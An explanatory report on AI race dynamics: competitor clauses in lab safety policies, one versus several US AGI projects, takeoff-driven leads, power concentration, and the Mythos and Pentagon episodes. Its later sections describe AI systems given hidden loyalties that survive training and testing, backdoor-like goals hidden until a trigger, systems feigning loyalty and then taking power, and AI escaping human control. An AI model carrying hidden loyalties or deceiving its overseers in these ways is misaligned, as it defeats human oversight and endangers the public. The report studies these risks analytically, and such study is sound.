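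Even an accurate comparison with a rival's model may not justify weaker safeguards. For deliberate misuse, it does so only if the attacker knows about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Some attackers will use the best-known product, and a downloadable model may need hardware and skills that they lack. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither model would help them do alone.

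The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose two labs each have 100 million users, and a chatbot gives disastrous medical advice to one user in a million with good safeguards and to five in a million with weak ones. If both labs have good safeguards, 200 people are harmed. If one lab weakens its safeguards, the number rises to 600, and if the other follows, it rises to 1,000. The second lab does as much damage as the first. Most frameworks cover only far larger disasters than this, but a similar problem arises when AI systems might escape human control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

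1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent.

The total could be higher if one escaped system helped another. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference, since it lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration when the company assesses misuse, but not when it assesses whether its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction, and it also covers AI systems that can improve themselves.

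Other industries rarely justify weaker safety measures by pointing to competitors. As Williams and colleagues point out, an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, while competitor clauses use the comparison to permit less safety.

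### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues also warn that increases in risk might each look acceptable but accumulate. Suppose two labs take turns releasing models, and each accepts a risk 10 percent above that of the other's latest model. If the risk starts at 1, then after n releases it is

1.1ⁿ.

The first four releases raise the risk to 1.10, 1.21, 1.33 and 1.46, and the next four raise it to 1.61, 1.77, 1.95 and 2.14. After eight releases, four from each lab, the risk has more than doubled, although neither lab exceeded its rival's level by more than 10 percent. With steps of 5 percent, doubling takes fifteen releases. If both labs had instead compared every model with the original level, neither could have gone above 1.1.

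OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's should prevent this spiral. If two labs both made that promise and judged each other correctly, neither could exceed the other's level of risk. But errors in judging the rival's risk could start the spiral again. If each lab overestimates the other's risk by 15 percent and then keeps its own 5 percent below that estimate, each release multiplies the true risk by 1.15 × 0.95, or about 1.09. After eight releases the risk has again doubled, although each lab believes it was the more careful one throughout.

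The promise also offers little protection against a third lab that ignores safety. If that lab's model is five times as risky as the others, both careful labs could let their own risk rise most of the way to that level and still have stronger safeguards than the third lab. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. It could happen suddenly, whereas the gradual increase might escape notice.

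### How Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with the broader clause in the table. The new clause applied if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The competitor no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe.

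Apart from these exceptions, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

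Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one developer might leave the world less safe, a collective action problem like the one Askell and colleagues had described. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts that any one company could slow development without regulation.

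Anthropic described its earlier policy as one that applied whether or not other developers did the same. This exaggerates the difference from the new policy, since the earlier one already had a clause about competitors. The more important change is that Anthropic, which before 2026 had to pause unless it could justify an exception, may now continue unless one of a few specific promises applies.

Two of those promises involve delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there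 is instead strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or soon will also has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any much better safeguard that a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay in the meantime.

The first promise closely resembles the 2013 model, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where the model predicts the least caution. Even if every lab adopted the second promise, it would require each lab to stay careful if all of them already were, but it would not require any lab to go first if none were.

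The timing of these promises depends on how Anthropic defines a highly capable model. In July 2026 it clarified that faster research by AI systems does not count as a dramatic acceleration if other factors are slowing progress and the overall pace is not rising. The promises could therefore take effect later than they would if the definition considered only AI's contribution to research. Since April, Anthropic has also made clear in the policy that it may consider pausing in other situations. Companies can still pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August 2026, but this option gives competitors less assurance than a commitment to pause.

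In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. His question is a serious one for the argument in favor of a single careful leader, which depends on promises like this. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it withdrew its promise to pause.

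In return, Anthropic now promises outsiders a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The report must acknowledge high absolute risks even if Anthropic thinks it adds little to the total. If a comparison with competitors is a major reason to proceed, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission. These requirements make it harder to use competition as an excuse, but they would not necessarily stop Anthropic from proceeding.

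### Use of the clauses and limits in law

There is no clear public example of a lab invoking one of these clauses. In July 2026, Anthropic still said that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while less careful ones moved ahead, had not occurred. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its formal clause. Google DeepMind makes no such promise, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's weak safeguards had influenced one of its releases. A company can also respond to competition by changing the policy itself, without invoking any clause, as Anthropic did with its revision.

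The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, appears to let them consider open-weight models when deciding how well to protect their own parameters from theft. This is reasonable, since a thief gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download a comparable one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may use the same reasoning to weaken safeguards against misuse or accidents.

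California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The passage METR quotes requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds, but does not set the thresholds or forbid clauses that depend on what competitors do. A company that relaxed its safeguards under such a clause in its published framework could therefore argue that it was complying with the law.

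The voluntary promises may not be in the document that the law covers. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for its obligations in California and Europe. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company can probably weaken a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without breaking its legal duty to follow its compliance framework.

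Lawsuits might restrain companies more. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine could say that its precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some places would still hold all five liable. A lab that had recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then removed them to match a competitor would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

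## One project or several: the arguments of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers and officials have argued about whether the United States should combine all its frontier AI development into one project.

### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known case for one project in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI by about 2027 and predicted that the US government would bring the leading labs into a national effort around then. He presented this partly as a forecast and partly as the least bad option.

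Aschenbrenner argued that a startup cannot protect its model parameters from a determined foreign intelligence service, so without government help China would steal them and any American lead would vanish. He also thought that an elected government, rather than a chief executive, should control a technology as important to the military as nuclear weapons. Finally, he argued that companies racing each other would have no time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, while a single project well ahead of China could. He thought a lead of one or two years would be long enough for this, but a lead of one or two months would not.

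*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build AGI, even if AGI is close and would let its owner dominate everyone else. For the opposing view, it quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and cites the 2024 report of a commission that advises Congress on China, which recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

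Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. Two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reply that racing also endangers the country that races, through misaligned AI, misuse, or a war started by a rival that fears being left behind.

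A small change to the payoffs shows how much this matters. Suppose that any race costs both countries 1.5. Racing alone now pays 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, but a country whose rival races still does better by racing too (0.5 instead of −1.5). If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 0.8.

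The numbers are illustrative, but in a situation like this one, announcing a national project to win the race could be self-defeating, because it would give the other country a reason to expect a race and join it.

### Racing at home and with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements in more detail. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. The paper uses "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, and "Western" to mean mostly American.

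A single project would have no domestic rivals to race against. Forethought thinks this gain might be modest, because teams inside a project can also compete and regulation could restrain a race between companies. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition. Rival companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

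The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power should speed up American development. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the five American labs together had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. A faster project could build a larger lead, which would let it slow down when its systems became dangerous.

But China might centralise too, and perhaps do it more efficiently. A single American project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. It might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. Forethought could not tell whether the race with China would become more or less intense.

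### Protecting models from theft

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on each, and easier access to the government's best defences. But it is also a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it harder and earlier. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings to protect. Forethought concludes that one project's model would probably be harder to steal but that China would also try harder to steal it. Centralising might therefore do more to stop terrorists and weaker states from getting models than to stop China.

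Forethought also expects the US government to be able and willing to secure several projects. Critics replied that overall security is only as good as that of the weakest project, since a thief needs to succeed only once. If each of five labs independently has a 10 percent chance of losing its model, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

A single project with the same protection would have a 10 percent chance. Five labs could match that only if the government cut each one's chance to about 2 percent.

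The calculation treats every theft as equally serious, which overstates the problem. A model stolen from a lab a year behind the leader may be no better than an open-weight model that anyone can download. The project with the weakest security matters most when it is close to the frontier, and several American labs are currently near it.

Another reply is that Forethought compares one project with several at the same date, while most of the dangers depend on how capable the systems are. If pooled computing power brings dangerous systems sooner, the single project has less time to secure them. Some critics instead expected centralising to slow progress a great deal. They pointed to nuclear fusion, where they thought progress had stalled after governments concentrated their funding on a few large projects, though others thought fusion research had centralised because it was difficult.

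### Concentration of power and Forethought's conclusion

Competing companies have to sell their best systems, or customers will go elsewhere. A lone project could keep its best systems to itself and leave the rest of the world much weaker. Officials would have only one project to deal with, so it would work more closely with the government, and the two would be less able to check each other. There would also be fewer outside experts with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing.

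A government could limit the project's power through its design. For example, the project could train the basic models and test them for safety, then let many private companies adapt and sell them. The government could also restrict the project's lobbying and media investments. Forethought considers such limits weaker than competition because they are policies, which a powerful project could later reverse or ignore.

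The paper tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good because of the risk from concentrated power. It describes this conclusion as very uncertain, but says that anyone who is very confident centralising would be good is mistaken. It argues that how well either arrangement is run probably matters more than whether there is one project or several, so it recommends measures that would help in both cases, such as better security and checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems.

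Forethought also disputes the claim that rising training costs make a single project inevitable. If a frontier model costs $100 billion to train and the whole market brings in $250 billion, two companies can each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. With three, each would earn about $83 billion, less than the training cost. High costs therefore limit the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. Competition could also lower prices and shrink total revenue, so the market may support fewer companies than this calculation suggests. The government could meet its security needs through contracts with several companies, as it does with weapons manufacturers.

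### How much depends on the risk of misalignment

Concentrated power is a danger only if people still control the AI. Forethought's team put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent and acknowledged that many others put it higher. Critics thought the team's whole conclusion depended on this estimate.

The invented figures below show why. In this example, a single project cuts the risk of AI escaping human control by a fifth but triples the chance that a few people seize power if AI stays under control.

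| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| A few people seize power, if AI stays under control | 5% | 15% |
| AI escapes control, optimistic view | 10% | 8% |
| Either disaster, optimistic view | 14.5% | 21.8% |
| AI escapes control, pessimistic view | 50% | 40% |
| Either disaster, pessimistic view | 52.5% | 49% |

People who agree about everything else should still prefer several projects if they are optimistic about misalignment and one if they are pessimistic. The choice also depends on whether centralising would make AI safer. Forethought doubts that it would, because it expects China to speed up.

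Fewer projects might be safer partly because each independent project is another chance to build a disastrous system. This argument is weaker if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if five labs would already fail because they share a flawed training method, a sixth lab using that method adds little risk.

### How a takeoff enlarges a lead

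Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the leading American labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. She argues that a gap of that size could become dangerous in a takeoff.

Suppose one lab is three months ahead when its AI systems begin to speed up its research tenfold. Three months later, its rival reaches the same point and gets the same speed-up. By then the leader has made

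3 × 10 = 30 months

of progress at the old pace. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the difference in capability is ten times what it was. In general, the gap is whatever the leader achieved in the last three months, so it keeps growing for as long as research keeps accelerating.

| Lead on the calendar | Research 3 times as fast | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months of old progress | 10 months | about 4 years |
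| 3 months | 9 months | 30 months | 12.5 years |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The largest figures are hard to believe, since research would probably run out of easy discoveries or computing power long before reaching them. Ten times as many researchers, human or artificial, also don't make research ten times as fast if they all have to wait for the same chips to run experiments. Rivals can catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying its published methods or stealing its model. But the leader could widen the gap by publishing less and using its income to buy more chips.

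The fifty-fold case comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published with several colleagues in April 2025. Its leading lab, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. By September 2027, its AI systems make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. A Chinese lab is only two months behind, and a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to keep going despite signs that the newest system is misaligned.

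In one ending, the committee keeps using the suspect system and humanity loses control. In the other, the government transfers most of the computing power of the other leading American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from about 20 percent to about 50. This gives OpenBrain enough of a lead to stop using the suspect system and build a safer one. The better ending depends on the kind of centralisation that Forethought had warned against a few months earlier, and it leaves a small committee in control of the world's most powerful AI. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that either ending is likely, but it shows how preventing a loss of control over AI can conflict with preventing a concentration of power.

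To control everyone else, a leader would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough to dominate the whole world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily have one. A company with much better AI would still need time to build factories and weapons, and other countries already have nuclear weapons. Cotra thinks it plausible that exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce would let a company develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Much depends on how far the takeoff goes before others respond.

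### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra expects that people will need AI to protect them from AI, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. If one company's systems were far better than all others, the police and the military might have to rely on that company to protect them from its own products. If those systems were loyal to the company, she writes, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself.

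The obvious remedy is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves less time for making AI safe. It would also be difficult to arrange. She prefers two other rules:

- A company must let anyone buy access to any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them to do otherwise.

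The first rule would prevent a company from using far better AI than everyone else. Other labs would still be less skilled than the leader, but the public would have the leader's tools. The rule could also force a company to choose between selling a dangerous model and not using it. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models in 2026 shows that this is already a practical problem. A company could also obey the rule but charge a price few could pay, or keep nearly all the computing power for itself. Forethought had suggested a similar rule that avoids part of the problem by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models slightly behind its best.

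The second rule leaves the company free to pull ahead but limits what it can do with its lead. Its weakness is that many harmful acts are legal and few laws cover how AI is trained. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives an example in which a lab trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction. They then obey an order to give the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty, because no law forbids it.

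Both rules need an outside party to check that companies comply, as Cotra herself says. Checking is the hardest part, because the rules matter most when a company's systems are more capable than the inspectors'.

### How a company or its leader could take power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need, in democracies as well as dictatorships. If robots replaced soldiers and obeyed one person, that person would not need to persuade anyone. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

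A company leader would probably not command an army, so his more likely route to power is through AI systems with a hidden loyalty to him. He would first replace most of the research staff with AI systems that follow his orders, then tell them to build that loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would do the same to the one after it, until the armed forces were using systems that had passed their tests but would later act on his behalf. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a chosen signal appears, so the basic idea works on a small scale. Nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive several generations of training and careful military testing.

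The leader could also keep the strongest systems to himself and use them to plan a political campaign, design weapons without human engineers who might report him, or break into robots that the military already uses. Exclusive access would make hidden loyalties easier to plant, because nobody else would have AI good enough to find them.

All of this is easier when one project is far ahead. Forethought considers the risk "significantly higher" with a sole frontier project, though still serious with several. With several suppliers, a government can buy its military systems from more than one, and rival labs can inspect each other's products. Forethought's coup report recommends both multiple suppliers and audits for hidden loyalties. It also advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other dangers. A powerful leader could dismantle many of these protections,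 but Forethought argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that leaders might never try to seize power if no clear opportunity arose.

A coup of this kind could happen even if no one had solved misalignment. A leader might use systems that only pretended to be loyal, and the coup could succeed until those systems took power for themselves.

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on internal deployment. It argued that a lab could automate its research with models it never released and pull far ahead while its public products showed nothing unusual. Outsiders might then not notice a misaligned system spreading through the company, or the company itself becoming too powerful. The report recommended rules on who may use internal systems and for what, and regular disclosure about them to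 the government.

Benchmarks and sales figures would not reveal such a lead, and rivals could not respond to it. In the 2013 model, the leader bases its precautions on how large it believes its lead is. If laboratories keep their internal progress secret, the leader knows the size of its lead no better than the public does.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, discusses a scenario that begins with the same kind of gap. One company's AI becomes far more advanced than the others' in a takeoff, and the company's executives come to dominate first the United States and then the world. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, had described this scenario as one of several ways AI could concentrate power.

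### Estimates of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a pseudonymous essay that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that depend on a company leader alone add up to about 8 percent.

Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If those two conditions together have only an even chance of being met, these cases add about 11.5 and 4 percentage points to the overall probability. The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings, and their ranges are wide. They are useful mainly for comparing one route with another.

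Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. A company acting alone is rated less likely, mainly because its own government would probably notice the threat and could step in. Apollo Research's argument about secret internal models bears on that assumption. If officials could not see how far ahead a lab was, they might act too late, and the 8 percent estimate would be too low.

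The figures also matter for Aschenbrenner's proposal. He wanted a national project partly so that no chief executive would control superintelligence. But if the government ran the only project, it could no longer act as an outside check, and the head of government would already be working with the leading developer. A reader's comment on Cotra's essay similarly called partial or full nationalisation a more likely danger than a company overpowering the state. Concentration under a government is therefore also a risk, and putting a single private leader under government control could make that larger risk worse.

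### Spending a lead on safety

The best argument for a single careful leader is that it can pause without being overtaken. In the 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer. A takeoff strengthens the argument, because AI could speed up safety research too. If AI made that research ten times faster, a lab that used a three-month lead entirely for safety would get thirty months' worth of work at the old pace, using the most capable systems it could still control. A lab in second place that tried the same thing would only fall further behind.

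Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a different reason for a careful lab to be in front. He argues that such a lab can raise other labs' standards in a "Race to the Top", because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. This works best for the leading company. He acknowledges the drawback that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By his account, Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

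Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The pseudonymous critic CA23, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), thinks Anthropic's behaviour points to something close to that. In CA23's view, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then pause to "burn its lead" on safety research. After that, it would complete the takeoff and gamble on a *pivotal act*, a drastic step that permanently changes the world's situation, such as stopping anyone else from building dangerous AI.

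CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully worked-out plans, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, and that the plan might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But the current situation suggests that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when the time comes to use it.

That figure is a judgement about the future that nobody outside the labs can check. The public rankings are consistent with a short lead. On Raschka's scale, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December, and OpenAI's best model scores higher than that one, so OpenAI's lag should be shorter. The labs' unreleased models could make the actual lead longer or shorter. A takeoff would widen the gap in capability, but it would not give the leader more time before its rival reached the same point.

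In less than a month, even a tenfold speed-up of safety research would produce less than ten months of work at the old pace. Some of the work would not speed up much, because people would still have to understand the results, test systems over time and decide whether to trust safety research done by an AI whose own safety is in doubt.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, modelled a rule under which a lab waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Over a whole takeoff, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A lab with a one-month lead that followed the rule alone would lose almost all of its lead by the second milestone.

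Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with the labs' plans to use AI for safety research, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, merging every American lab would not give them enough time, and some agreement with China would probably be necessary. If he is too pessimistic and a year would suffice, a single project might be enough, but only if it got a year ahead of everyone else and then chose to stop.

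Such a lead would also give the project a year in which nobody could match it. The project could spend that year on safety, but nobody outside could make it do so. Working ten times faster than before, it could instead use the year to make what was once ten years of progress. Cotra's rules and Forethought's audits are meant to give a leader time for safety work without the power that comes with the lead. Neither has yet been tested on a leader that far ahead.

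## Anthropic's Mythos models and the reaction to them, early 2026 to August 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into computer systems to sell to the public. Anthropic's position is the closest real case so far to the single leader that researchers had been debating, although the model's lead over its rivals probably lasted months rather than years. Anthropic alone chose who could use the model. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI, and in June a government order led it to switch off its newest models for almost three weeks.

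### What Mythos Preview could do

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash a system, take it over or steal data. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the program's developers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. Finding one used to take rare expertise. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

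DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Mythos Preview could also turn 72.4 percent of the vulnerabilities it identified into working attacks. The CyberGym scores show a large improvement between Anthropic's models, but they do not show how far behind the other labs were.

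Anthropic reported that the model had scored higher than any other so far on a range of coding tests, and attributed its hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason. Any lab whose model reached the same general level would therefore probably get the same hacking skill without aiming for it. Anthropic expected others to catch up soon, including some that might not be careful.

Apollo Research had warned in 2025 that a lab could pull far ahead with internal models that nobody outside knew about. Anthropic instead announced its lead and published a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. But the disclosure was voluntary, and it came after Anthropic and some partners had used the model for several weeks.

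### Who got access

Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable Opus model first. It wanted defenders to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar tool, so it set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access.

The eleven named partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on.

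The list included Google, a direct competitor, but not OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be better placed to run such work, but until then Anthropic, a private company, was deciding who could use the best available tool to defend themselves.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before Mythos was publicly known. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a military agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions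 and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Together, the threats implied both that Claude endangered national security and that the country could not do without it.

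The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes one of the two lawsuits that followed. The case has two branches because Hegseth used two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with it |
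| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the measures in her case |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation in its case |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, two to one |
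| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions and had denied it a fair hearing.

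The Pentagon held that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which a senior official wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026) made a similar case from a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agreed that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

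Lin found that Anthropic could not access the military's copy of Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government was illegally retaliating against a critic. She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos at the same time. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

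The appeals court applied a broader law. Its majority held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Good motives did not matter under that law. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms, and that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

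At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is unpredictable. Anthropic differed because it had refused and said why, so the case depends mostly on whether the government may treat such a refusal as a security risk.

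The designation upheld by the appeals court remains in force, but Lin struck down the other. Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

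The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC story summarised in the Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon missed its August target because so many of its systems contained Claude. It has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead.

Rival AI suppliers made the ban practical. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, he would have had to accept its terms or compel it to drop them. Competition therefore limited one company's power over an elected government. It also made the company's safety restrictions less effective, because a lab that refuses to support autonomous weapons cannot prevent their use if another lab will supply the AI.

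### The order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* described it as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model.

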